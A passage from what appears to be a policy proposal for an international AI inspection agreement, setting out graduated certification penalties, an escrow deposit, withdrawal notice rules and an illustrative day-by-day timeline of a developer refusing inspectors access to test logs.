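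Losing certification should harm a developer more, provided the twenty governments buy AI services only from currently certified developers. The World Bank similarly excludes firms that obstruct its audits. The governments should write the certification requirement into their purchasing rules in advance. Otherwise a minister whose department depends on the developer's model will find a reason to make an exception.

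The penalty should grow in steps, as it did for factories under the accord. At first, only the model that inspectors could not examine would lose its certificate, and members would stop signing new contracts for it. If the refusal continued, the whole company would lose its certificate. Hospitals and tax offices should have at least six months to replace services they already use, because members would hesitate to apply a penalty that shut down their own computer systems overnight.

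A deposit adds a smaller penalty that takes effect sooner. The developer could place $10 million in escrow, and $1 million of it would go to independent safety research each time the panel finds a refusal unjustified. The money should not go to the inspectorate, because it would then profit from finding refusals.

The developer also needs a remedy that works within hours. If an inspector breaks the security rules, the developer should be able to remove that person at once and suspend access to the affected material until the panel decides the matter. If the panel finds that the developer had no good reason, the suspension counts as a refused visit.

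Either side can leave the agreement by giving 12 months' notice. If a week's notice were enough, a developer could respond to an unfavourable draft by leaving almost immediately. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, which North Korea gave in 1993 before suspending its withdrawal one day short of the deadline. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. To prevent similar arguments, the AI agreement should state that a withdrawn notice has no effect and that a new one restarts the full 12 months.

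The inspectorate should publish any notice of withdrawal on the day it arrives. Visits would continue for the full year of notice, and the developer would get its deposit back only after the final report. The duties to keep secrets, preserve logs and arbitrate earlier disputes should continue after the agreement ends. The agreement should renew automatically at the end of each three-year term unless a party gives notice, so that a developer cannot leave unannounced by not answering a renewal letter.

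### A refused visit, day by day

Suppose the developer plans to release a model on Monday 22 March 2027. Inspectors are due to start examining it on 1 March, 15 working days earlier. The developer refuses them access to the test logs, saying the logs come from an unrelated experiment. The US letter of no objection covers the visit, and no government order forbids it. The periods below are illustrative.

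| Day | Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The developer refuses, and must preserve all logs and a copy of the model |
| 1 | 2 March | It gives written reasons and proposes an equivalent check |
| 2 | 3 March | The inspectorate rejects the proposal and goes to the expert panel |
| 7 | 8 March | The panel holds a private hearing by video |
| 10 | 11 March | The panel rules that the logs do belong to the new model |
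| 14 | 15 March | Last day for the developer to admit the inspectors |
| 15 | 16 March | If it has not, the inspectorate publishes a notice, $1 million leaves the deposit, and arbitration begins |
| 21 | 22 March | If the release goes ahead, the model has no certificate and members sign no new contracts for it |
| 45 | 15 April | The tribunal holds its first hearing |
| 92 | 1 June | If inspectors still have no access, the whole company loses its certificate |
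| 183 | 31 August | The tribunal gives its award |
| 190 | 7 September | The inspectorate publishes the award, with technical secrets removed |

If the panel misses its deadline or cannot agree, either side can go to arbitration, so neither can object, as the brands did, that no decision was made. If the panel sides with the developer, the inspectorate pays for the hearing and the developer keeps its full deposit.

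If the developer admitted inspectors on day 14, they would have only five working days before the planned release. They could probably read the logs in that time but not repeat the tests. The developer could keep its certificate by postponing the release to give the inspectors their full 15 days. It would have to choose between delaying the release and losing the certificate, and the inspectorate would not need any power to stop the release.

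At the accord's pace, the tribunal for the same dispute would form in late September 2027 and decide in April 2028 that it could hear the case, and the parties would settle in August 2028. Anthropic released two new models in September 2026 alone, so even the faster award on day 183 might concern a model that the developer had already replaced. The award would still determine what the disputed clause meant for later visits.

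A forbidden training run could also finish before the expert panel rules. The 100,000 chips in Texas provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so a run that needed 20 million chip-hours would take just over eight days if it used every chip. If it began on the morning of the refusal, it would finish on 9 March, two days before the panel's ruling. The daily hashes and preserved logs would still give inspectors a good chance of detecting it afterwards.
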